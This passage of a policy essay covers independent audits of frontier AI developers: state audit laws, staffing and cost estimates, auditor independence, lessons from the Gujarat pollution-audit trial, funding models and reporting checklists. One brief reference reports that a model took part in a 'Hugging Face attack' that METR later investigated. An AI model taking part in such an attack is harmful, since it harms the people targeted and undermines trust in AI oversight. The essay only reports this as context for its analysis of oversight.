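Illinois has gone furthest among the states. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the state's audits as part of a wider shift from companies' own documentation to independent verification. An annual audit could uncover the nine unpublished runs, but it could come many months after the release, and the company could ask to redact the details. Levi and colleagues warn of an emerging patchwork of state laws, although the three acts are similar enough that one report could satisfy most of their requirements.

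Statutory access would let a public authority inspect the evidence without relying on a company's consent or on an auditor the company hired. Of the four, only the EU has it. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic didn't give Britain's AI Security Institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although a few days later Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but when access is voluntary, a company can withhold access to the model that most needs checking. Hungary has proposed going beyond the EU's current powers by placing the bloc's own safety teams inside the leading companies.

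Giving outsiders access to a model creates risks. Each additional person who can reach the model's weights or a list of its weaknesses could leak them, and a regulator that tests a model and takes no action may seem to have approved it. These are good reasons to limit inspections to specific claims and to keep the most sensitive material on the company's premises, but a regulator should still be able to ask how many times a company ran a test.

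## The staff, skills and time that assessment needs

A regulator could probably score the chemical and biological tests in a year's worth of major model reports with two full-time staff. Auditing the companies that wrote the reports takes far more work and a wider range of skills, and few organisations can do it.

### Scoring a year's reports

The estimate below is illustrative, and its timings are assumptions. Suppose a long report contains ten benchmarks, all with human baselines. Five are multiple choice, and 15 STREAM criteria apply to each. The other five are open-ended with one kind of grader, so 18 criteria apply to each. Another five criteria, on interpretation, apply once to the whole report. Each reader therefore makes 5 × 15 + 5 × 18 + 5 = 170 judgments.

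| Task | Calculation | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the report, listing the tests, choosing companion documents | One person | 5 |
| Independent scoring | 170 judgments × 6 minutes × 2 readers | 34 |
| Adjudication meeting | 170 judgments × 2 minutes × 3 people | 17 |
| Company's comments, final checks and publication | Mostly one person | 14 |
| **Total** | | **70** |

The six minutes per judgment is the least certain number. The total falls to 53 hours at three minutes and rises to 121 hours at 15 minutes, which is plausible when the details are scattered across appendices.

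If eight companies each publish five reports a year, scoring all 40 takes 2,800 hours. One person works about 1,600 hours a year after holidays, training and meetings, so the scoring needs about two people, or three at the slower pace. Adding hacking, loss of control and safeguards would bring the total to about seven people if each took as long as biology. That total excludes the time needed to write criteria for those chapters and the time specialists spend judging whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions.

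Releases also come in bunches. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, for example, came out within weeks of one another. Three people working on nothing else would need about two weeks to score three such reports, so a regulator that staffs for the yearly average will fall behind in busy months.

### How much more an audit takes

Apollo Research's four-month pilot at OpenAI will take about 3,200 hours if all six team members work on it full time. That is more than the estimate for scoring all 40 reports. Other assessments are smaller. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and METR took nine weeks to review one section of Anthropic's February report.

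Most outside assessors get less time than that. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that assessment windows rarely exceeded a few weeks and were often only days, whereas certification in aviation and nuclear safety takes months. Assessors lose some of that time to technical problems. Companies limit how many requests assessors can send, some software faults appear only after a test has run for hours, and a company may update the model midway, which invalidates earlier results.

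Computing can cost as much as staff. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article excerpted by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that METR used about $400,000 of API credits to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI provided the credits free. At an assumed staff cost of $150 an hour, the 2,800 hours needed to score a year of reports would cost about the same, $420,000.

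### The skills, and who needs vetting

Two careful readers with some knowledge of AI testing can apply most of STREAM. An audit needs a broader team:

| Role | Main work | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts, such as virologists and hackers | Judging whether a test measures a skill that an attacker needs | Vetting and a secure room for hazardous questions and answers |
| Evaluation scientists | Checking elicitation and rerunning tests | A secure connection to unreleased models, or work at the company |
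| Statisticians | Sampling records, calculating uncertainty, measuring agreement between readers | Usually only anonymised logs |
| Security staff | Checking how the company protects its models, and protecting the assessor's own files | Strict vetting, because they see the company's defences |
| Lawyers | Drafting formal requests, judging redactions and deciding whether an error is material | Unredacted text under a duty of confidentiality |

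Assessors need a government security clearance only for classified material, and it is separate from vetting by the company or the assessor. A virologist can judge most biology tests without a clearance, but might need one to compare a model's answer with what a government knows about real weapons programmes. Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting the risk of leaks by running background checks, dividing sensitive information among auditors, and showing some of it to only part of the team, on the company's premises.

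Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team should have a counterpart for every role on the development team, because auditors can't check work that none of them understands. This makes sense for an audit of a whole company but is excessive for checking a single claim. METR, for example, could find the error in Anthropic's account of its staff survey without an expert on computer chips.

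Few organisations employ all these people. Brundage and colleagues therefore expect auditors to hire specialist subcontractors or form consortia, with a lead auditor responsible for the scope, the conclusions and the final report. Without a clear lead, each firm could assume that another had checked a difficult point.

### What the public agencies have

Early staffing and funding figures give a rough idea of the agencies' scale. When the European Commission set up the AI Office in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including technologists, lawyers, economists and administrators. The office also works on research and industrial policy, so only some staff are available to check models. Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the federal testing centre now called the Center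 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). All three figures are at least two years old, and none shows how many people read model reports.

California sends its internal-use summaries to an emergency services agency, and New York has put its new office inside a financial regulator. Both will probably have to hire or borrow people who understand AI tests. This could be difficult because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, government agencies often can't match private salaries or keep specialists. They also warn that an overseer without its own technical expertise can become a "rubber stamp" for the company it oversees.

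Administration alone can be expensive. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that running a register of AI auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The estimate was for an earlier version of the bill and covered the website, staff, complaints and coordination with enforcement agencies. Even the lower figure, which doesn't include checking any reports, is more than ten times the $420,000 estimate for scoring 40 reports.

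### How many organisations can audit a frontier developer

Brundage and colleagues give as examples four specialised private evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular) and two government agencies (CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute). OpenAI's November 2026 agreements add Transluce and Goodfire, which makes at least eight organisations with relevant experience.

Fewer assessors could audit a whole company. SecureBio specialises in biology, and even METR's reviews covered only particular sections or risks. Accenture has the staff for large audits but has not yet built a record of this work.

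### What California, Virginia and Congress have done

California passed two laws in September 2026 to make it easier to identify competent auditors. Under SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. These are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system. The agency has to consider at least whether an applicant:

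- can assess those risks and choose suitable metrics and methods;
- has staff with enough technical expertise;
- manages its conflicts of interest;
- is independent of the company it assesses.

Applicants must also describe the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency needs procedures for suspending an IVO that misrepresents its findings, keeps poor records or has cybersecurity lapses. Working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, will advise on the standards.

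The 2028 deadline is for the criteria, so the first designations could come later. SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire an IVO. Companies do have some reason to pay for an audit voluntarily, because one that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence, though not conclusive, if someone sues over harm from an AI system.

An earlier draft of the law would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards for AI across many industries. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the necessary expertise, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final law has no commission, so that objection no longer applies, but the agency still has to find the expertise.

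AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody can offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must pay an annual fee, sign a statement that they followed the rules, and show their registration number in advertisements. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor or refer the case to the attorney general.

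A regulator will be able to use the register to check who an auditor is and whether the agency has removed them. The register will give little indication of whether the auditor can spot a badly elicited virology test, which is closer to what the IVO criteria are for. An accountancy licence is no evidence of skill in testing AI either, but the act exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its reporting and independence rules, since the state's accountancy board already regulates them.

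Virginia has only commissioned a study. HB 797, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026), requires a legislative commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible and what it would cost. The commission has to examine licensing only if it recommends such a framework. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says the act instructs the commission to recommend licensing legislation, which goes further than the text. The legislature added $25,000 to the commission's budget for the study, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

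In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a more ambitious federal proposal, a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. Under the bill, CAISI would license IVOs, review their findings and discipline those that broke the rules. Large developers would have to hire a licensed IVO to check them twice a year. That would create steady demand for auditors, but CAISI would need staff to supervise them.

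### Accreditation and auditing the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a professional qualification with several tiers. The basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then earn endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or capability testing. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work under supervision, so a virologist could help with one test without becoming a professional auditor.

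Universities may be the quickest source of new auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest extra training for graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors, many of whom already have the technical skills and could use the income. But some of these academics will want jobs at the companies they audit, and an accreditation exam can't remove that conflict of interest.

They also want a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. It would be a non-profit, so it could pay higher salaries than government, but a government would approve its standards. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation and test an audit's quality by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access.

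Repeating audits would show how often two competent teams reach the same conclusion, which nobody can learn from a certificate. But the new oversight body would need the same scarce experts as the auditors and the AI companies. Oversight also doesn't guarantee careful work. PCAOB inspections have repeatedly found box-ticking and poor attention to detail at financial auditors, and financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

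Liability could also keep auditors out of the market. A company that blamed an audit for a fall in its share price could sue a small audit firm for far more than the firm's fee, so the firm might refuse to examine the riskiest models. Brundage and colleagues recommend narrow legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, but they caution against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm.

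### Has Illinois required a profession that doesn't exist?

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, according to the law firm Clark Hill. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, object that the act describes "a profession that does not exist" because it doesn't provide for a licence, a register or a disciplinary board.

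The column argues that nobody is ready to audit AI companies. Large accounting firms know how to check a company against a written set of controls, but would have to build AI expertise into their methods. Specialised evaluators have that expertise, but they mostly test models, and many have research relationships with the companies they would audit. The column says the act forbids such relationships, but the rule it describes concerns shared financial interests, which a research relationship doesn't always involve.

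Both writers co-founded an AI assurance company that could gain from a new profession. They support the audit requirement and don't call the missing profession a flaw in the law. They compare the situation to the early days of product testing, grain grading and financial auditing, when people first found a way to measure something and a profession then grew up around the measurement. The financial example partly supports Illinois's approach, because the writers say the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 built the auditing profession.

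The industry groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress made a similar argument against the bill itself, calling its audit requirement premature because certified auditors, methods and safety standards didn't yet exist. In California, business groups opposing AB 1405 had described the AI auditing ecosystem as "virtually non-existent". The Assembly committee's analysis lists several bills, including SB 53, that lost their audit requirements before they passed, and suggests that the lack of rules for auditors was the main obstacle.

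*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the requirement will encourage people to develop the expertise. It also calls the audit modest, because the auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, not whether the model is safe. This somewhat understates the difficulty, because checking compliance with the act's ban on misleading statements also takes technical judgment.

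Few people are required. Suppose Illinois's law covers eight companies and each audit takes six people four months, as in Apollo Research's pilot. That is 16 full-time auditors if the audits are spread over the year, or 48 if all eight happen at once. A few existing organisations working with accounting firms could plausibly supply that many auditors by 2028, though not if the best-qualified evaluators all have conflicts of interest.

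The objection is therefore a better reason to write standards quickly than to drop the audits. Without a legal requirement, few firms have a reason to train auditors, and legislators then hear that they can't require audits because there are no auditors. But California's measures will come too late to help much with Illinois's first audits. California's IVO criteria are due on the day Illinois's audit duty begins, and its register is due a year later. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that Illinois's emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit, which the agency could do sooner.

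### What agencies can share or automate

Agencies can share almost all the work of scoring public reports. If the EU and the three states each scored the same 40 reports, they would spend 11,200 hours on work that one joint team could do in 2,800. They could also share training material, adjudicated examples and a list of the details companies most often omit. One agency can reuse another's grades if it knows which versions of the report and the standard the readers used.

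Confidential evidence is harder to share. The EU AI Office can't simply pass a company's unredacted filing to New York. Each authority also has to decide for itself whether a company broke the law it enforces. Agencies can still avoid some duplication by accepting the same audit. SB 813 requires California's agency to accept audits prepared for similar requirements where practicable, provided they also meet California's requirements.

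In the 70-hour example, an automated scoring tool that halved the readers' time would save only 17 hours, about a quarter of the total, because people would still have to settle disagreements, consider the company's comments and check the final text. Automation could help more in audits, where software can search thousands of transcripts, rerun tests and detect changes to a model. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to rely heavily on automation because the industry is growing fast, but they still want people to look for new kinds of failure without a fixed script.

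Using AI to investigate AI also creates a conflict. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. An auditor can reduce this conflict by checking a sample of the findings by hand or with another company's model. Software can't replace a private conversation with an employee who changed a survey answer, or take responsibility for the signed conclusion.

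## Who pays the assessor and how independence is protected

When an AI company wants an outside assessment, it usually chooses the assessor, decides what the assessor can see, and often pays for the work. It can also decline to invite the same assessor back. Brundage and colleagues report that assessment organisations are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from the companies. Because most assessments are voluntary, even an assessor that takes no money from a developer has to stay on reasonable terms with it to test its next model.

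### How an honest finding gets softer

Suppose the invented company whose model scored 62% on a virology test hires an assessor to check its claim that the model could not meaningfully help someone trying to make a pathogen.

The company is choosing among three candidates for assessor. Two treat any score above the virologists' average as a warning sign. The third sincerely believes that written tests reveal little about laboratory work, and wants to see a human trial before calling a model dangerous. By hiring the third, the company makes a finding of danger less likely before anyone runs a test.

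The fee covers two weeks of work, which is long enough to rerun the test with a plain prompt but not to try better prompts and tools. The company also supplies the version of the model without safeguards for only the last three days. The assessor therefore measures a lower score than more thorough testing would have produced.

The assessor's evidence would justify writing either "not supported" or the gentler "not fully supported". The assessor hopes to test the company's next model, due in three months, so the gentler phrase seems more constructive. The company then removes the scores from individual runs, saying they are confidential.

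Every sentence in the published report is accurate, but an assessor with more time and no financial stake in the next contract might have told readers that the company's claim was wrong.

This pressure doesn't always succeed. METR found the evidence in part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report inadequate while Anthropic still had the right to veto the review, and Anthropic later gave METR more access. Outsiders can't tell how often it does succeed, because they can't distinguish a finding that was softened from one that was mild from the start.

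### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from a two-year randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, a court order had required each highly polluting factory to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the factory chose and paid.

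The system already had safeguards. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a dishonest auditor. Yet plants and auditors told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed in the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

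- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average.
- They sent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges weren't allowed to audit this class of plant themselves, so they weren't competing for the work.
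- In the second year, they paid auditors according to accuracy. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also rechecked plants in the old system. The clearest results were for particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution. Auditors had reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the legal limit, but the researchers found that 59% did. Auditors had also placed 73% of plants just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while the researchers found only 19% in that range.

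Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut that share by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the result.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, though this figure depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halved the effect. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

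Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years if, for example, the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors. The reforms didn't end false reporting. Under the new rules, auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

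### What the experiment means for AI

The experiment shows that auditors' incentives can matter more than their competence or the written rules. But the 80% figure is not a forecast for AI, because many Gujarat auditors apparently invented readings without taking measurements, and nobody has shown that AI assessors do anything similar.

Rechecking a sample of the auditor's tests is the safeguard that transfers best to AI audits. If a second team reran a random 20% of the tests in every audit, an auditor who had skewed five results would have about a 67% chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8⁵). This works for a benchmark score, which another team can reproduce with the same model and settings. It works less well for a judgment that catastrophic risk is "very low", because a second team would only be offering another opinion.

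Random assignment is harder because there are fewer assessors to choose from. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms worked at the sampled plants, whereas only about eight organisations have relevant experience of assessing frontier AI, and perhaps one or two can check a given specialty. A regulator could instead choose from the qualified assessors and keep each one in place for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they certainly would at an AI company. Either approach would need legal force, since a company could otherwise refuse entry to an assessor it dislikes.

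Gujarat is a warning to legislators because it adopted only the parts of the model that were easier to administer, and so lost some of the protection that the trial had tested. The regulator adopted random assignment and fixed fees in 2015 but had still not introduced on-site rechecks in 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organisation that helped to fund the trial. Duflo and colleagues had argued that the parts depend on one another, because an auditor who faces no checks can take the higher fee and still accept a side payment from the plant. Officials gave no reason for leaving out the rechecks, though 3ie suggests that money, staffing or the influence of existing auditors may have played a part. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the model and changed nothing.

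### Lessons from accountants and credit ratings

When the United States created the PCAOB to oversee financial auditors, it let companies keep hiring and paying their own. Congress left out a requirement that companies change auditors regularly, which three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported. The commission did restrict the other services that auditors could sell to their clients. Brundage and colleagues want the same separation in AI, so that an assessor has no large consulting contract to lose by publishing a critical report. Inspecting auditors doesn't remove their dependence on clients, so a body that oversees AI auditors would still need rules about who hires them.

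Credit ratings show that how much an assessor depends on a company's business matters too. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies appeared to have more business at stake.

Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An AI assessor would struggle to stay below either figure. With eight equal clients, each would provide 12.5% of its income, and with four, 25%. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that assessors could take other work to reduce their dependence. A higher limit is easier to meet, but it lets assessors depend more on a single client.

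### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues discuss several alternatives but recommend none, because evidence on them is limited. Most of the drawbacks below follow from who would control the money.

| Source of money | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory levy on AI companies | Steady income that no single company can withdraw | Needs a law, and companies may gain influence over the body that spends it |
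| Voluntary pooled fund | Companies could start it quickly | Contributors can leave, or favour assessors they all find comfortable |
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They care about the losses they cover, and may exclude the worst ones |
| Business customers | They want products that work | They have little reason to pay for checks on a company's internal use of a model |
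| Philanthropy | No payment from the company under assessment | Unpredictable, and donors may have their own stakes or strong views |
| Government budget or regulator-run pool | A public body can choose the assessor | Depends on politics, and on officials who can recognise good work |

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls for a voluntary, shared AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring in its founding members and provide the first money. Pooling the money would weaken the link between each company and its assessor. But the Forum is the companies' own industry body, so if it also chose the assessors, the companies would collectively be choosing their own assessors.

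The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate institution to accredit and fund evaluators. That is closer to Gujarat's central pool, provided the institution also assigns assessors to companies. If companies could pick from its list, they could still look for a lenient assessor.

Cost is a weak objection to a levy. Suppose an audit takes 3,200 hours, the figure for Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI if its team works full time, and staff cost $150 an hour. Eight audits would cost about $3.8 million. A levy of 0.1% on eight companies with revenue of $500 million each, the level at which the state laws call a developer "large", would raise $4 million. Computing could add a lot to the cost, but the leading companies have revenue far above $500 million.

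Insurance looks less promising for catastrophic risk. Brundage and colleagues consider insurers natural clients for auditors because insurers profit from measuring risk accurately. But they also mention that insurers have asked governments for decisions about excluding AI risks from their policies. An insurer whose policies exclude pandemics has no financial reason to pay a virologist to assess whether a model could help start one. Even if it did pay, it might keep the findings to itself.

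Of these options, a compulsory levy spent by a body outside the industry comes closest to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. Under Illinois's law, each company still hires its own auditor.

### What AEF-1 requires

As long as companies choose their own assessors, independence depends largely on the terms assessors insist on. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published a common standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. Its founding members include METR, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

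AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. An assessor's payment can't depend on the results, and the assessor has to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. Assessors should choose their own methods, so that they aren't merely confirming an approach the company selected. They should also have adequate access and disclose any limits on that access or on publication.

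SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has explained how it applies these conditions. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others, and it discloses in its public reports which arrangement applied. It also states when its access was too limited to assess something important, and whether any text it redacted materially affects the conclusions.

It has also added its own practices. It keeps some questions private, publishes its own reports, and puts unique marker text in its tests to detect leaks. It gives developers only summary scores, which makes it harder for them to train a model to do well on particular questions, and it publishes corrections if it finds an error or changes its mind.

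These rules deal well with a company that tries to buy or edit a result. They do less about personal ties, as Bak-Coleman (2026) complains in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. His deliberately absurd example is a man who co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

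Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. He also objects that the standard requires disclosure when a competitor owns the assessor but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling it. He adds that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The Forum could fix most of these gaps with a longer disclosure form and a few prohibitions.

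His objection about future access is harder to answer. An assessor can promise to ignore the prospect of another invitation, but only the company, or a law that binds it, can guarantee that the assessor will keep its access after a critical report.

AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says companies shouldn't own or govern the organisations they embed, or have other significant commercial business with them. The condition on commercial business could rule out a consultancy that earns large fees from selling or installing a company's models. The letter also asks companies to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements, which would make it harder for a company to rely on one friendly assessor.

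Neither the standard nor the letter has legal force. The EU's AI Office is developing requirements for evaluators that companies hire under the Code of Practice. In June, it asked for experts' views in the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). It has since presented a report on the resulting workshop, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Binding requirements could settle questions on which AEF-1 requires only disclosure, such as how much of an assessor's income may come from one company.

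### Staff who change sides

Many people who can assess a frontier model learned how at an AI company, and many could earn more by going back. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a "revolving door" between the companies, the Forum's members and the charities that fund them. Its examples include Page Hedley, chief executive of Guidelight, who used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was also a founding adviser to Transluce.

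Having worked at a company isn't evidence that an assessor softened a finding about it, and former employees may know best where its weaknesses are. But ties between assessors matter when one rechecks another's work. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the rechecks couldn't compete for the audits. A small group of AI evaluators with shared advisers and donors would find that separation hard to copy.

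The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which people who leave a company can't audit it and auditors can't join a company they have audited. Brundage and colleagues recommend both restrictions but don't specify how long they should last. They estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating frontier AI safety at specialised organisations, so a long ban could exclude much of the available expertise.

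They compromise by letting a recent employee do a narrow technical job as a subcontractor, but not lead the audit. For example, a former OpenAI engineer could explain how to read the company's training logs, while somebody else decided whether the logs supported its claims. The lead auditor shouldn't own shares in the company, and everyone else on the team should disclose theirs. Former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly, so requiring them to sell wouldn't always work.

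Job offers need a separate rule, because the conflict begins before anyone changes employer. An assessor could require staff to report any job approach from a company they are assessing, and take them off the work if they want to pursue it. A ban on joining the company afterwards would be stronger, but staff would be giving up some of the best-paid jobs in the field, so assessors might have to pay them more to accept it.

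### Lawsuits, suspended accounts and lost access

Independent researchers, like auditors, risk a lawsuit by publishing unfavorable findings. To test a model's safeguards, researchers often have to ask it for forbidden material, which can breach the company's terms of service. Brundage and colleagues warn that they may avoid such tests, or keep quiet about the results, for fear of losing their accounts or facing legal action.

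The legal "safe harbour" they recommend for auditors would also cover these researchers, provided the researchers disclose problems responsibly and do not steal or misuse sensitive information. Companies could adopt part of this without a law by promising not to suspend or sue people who follow published rules, as many already do for researchers who report security flaws. The EU Code similarly bans legal action against independent evaluators, but it binds only the companies that sign it.

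The protection shouldn't cover careless work. If an auditor accurately reports that the invented company's model averaged 71% over ten runs and the share price falls, the company shouldn't be able to recover its losses from the auditor. But if the auditor had the logs of all ten runs and endorsed the published 62% without opening them, people harmed by relying on that endorsement should still be able to sue the auditor.

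Companies can also retaliate by withholding information. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can. For example, an auditor who can't see the logs would decline to endorse the score and tell readers why. This gives the company a reason to cooperate during an audit, but the company can still choose another assessor next time. A rule that required companies to announce when they drop an assessor, and let the assessor publish its account of any disagreement, would at least make that decision public.

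## What leads companies to report more fully

A company that gets a poor grade for its model report may respond by disclosing more next time, publishing less, or no longer cooperating with the scorers. Nobody appears to have tested how companies respond to STREAM grades. The closest evidence comes from a broader index that has graded AI companies since 2023, and from medicine, where journals have used reporting checklists since the 1990s.

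### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index lists 100 items about a company's leading model and gives the company one point for each item it discloses. The items cover how the company built the model, the model itself (including tests of its risks), and what happens after release. Two researchers independently score every item, and the company can respond before the scores become final.

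| Edition | Companies | Who gathered the information | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The researchers, from public sources | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | The companies, in reports written for the index | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

Changes in method account for much of the rise and fall. In 2024, companies' reports each gave new information on an average of 16.6 items. For 2025, Wan and colleagues kept only nine criteria unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones, some of them stricter. The number of companies that wrote reports also fell, from 14 in 2024 to seven of the 23 contacted in 2025. One company declined because its team was too busy, and another because it didn't consider itself an AI developer. Companies that didn't write reports scored about half as high as those that did, partly because outsiders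 can't find unpublished facts.

The 17-point fall is therefore a poor measure of how much less companies disclosed, but some of the decline was real. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower. The other two, IBM and Writer, improved a lot, with IBM rising from 64 to 95. Stanford HAI, which houses the index, concluded in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* that scores depend mainly on how much each company prioritises transparency, not on industry-wide incentives. The range of scores, from 14 to 95, supports that view.

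The eight companies that had signed all or part of the EU's Code of Practice scored 11.2 points higher on average than the five that hadn't. Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped to write the Code, don't think the Code caused the difference. It came out midway through their work, when fines were still a year away. Companies that were already more open may also have been more willing to sign. Without IBM, the signatories' lead shrinks to about four points. A later edition could test the Code's effect better, because the Commission can now impose fines.

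### What medicine learned from its checklists

CONSORT, the checklist for reports of randomised trials, dates from 1996, and by 2012 more than 600 journals endorsed it. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT reported trials more completely than other journals on 25 of 27 measures, although only five of the differences were statistically significant. For example, their papers were 81% more likely to explain properly how the researchers had hidden upcoming treatment assignments from the staff enrolling patients.

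Those evaluations compared journals that had endorsed CONSORT with others, or compared reporting before and after a journal endorsed it or CONSORT was published. Because none was a randomised experiment, any difference could have arisen because careful journals were more likely to endorse the checklist or because reporting was improving anyway. Three of the review's five authors had also led CONSORT's development.

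Two randomised trials found much less benefit. In one, *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016), 46 journals asked authors who were revising papers to use a website. It randomly gave some authors a CONSORT checklist tailored to their trial, and gave the rest only a tool for drawing a diagram of patient numbers. Across 197 papers, authors with the checklist reported 51% of the important items and the others reported 47%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2 to 10 percentage points, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with the 15-point improvement the researchers had hoped for.

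Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) tested whether asking researchers to complete ARRIVE, a checklist for reports of animal experiments, led them to report more fully (*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*). The journal PLOS ONE asked researchers submitting 845 randomly chosen manuscripts to complete the checklist and give the page where each item appeared. It handled another 844 manuscripts as usual. Among the papers it later accepted, the checklist group did clearly better on only one of 38 items, the details of animal husbandry. These were adequate in 74% of that group's papers, compared with 52% in the other group. No paper in either group complied fully.

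PLOS ONE never compared the completed checklists with the papers, which may explain the weak result. Hair and colleagues cite more encouraging research on ten Nature journals, where reporting improved relative to comparison journals after editors made a checklist mandatory. That research wasn't randomised, so it is weaker evidence that the mandate caused the improvement. Endorsing a reporting standard without enforcing it looks much less promising. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd*, another non-randomised comparison, found no significant difference in fully reported items between journals that supported ARRIVE and those that didn't.

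### Checking papers against registered plans

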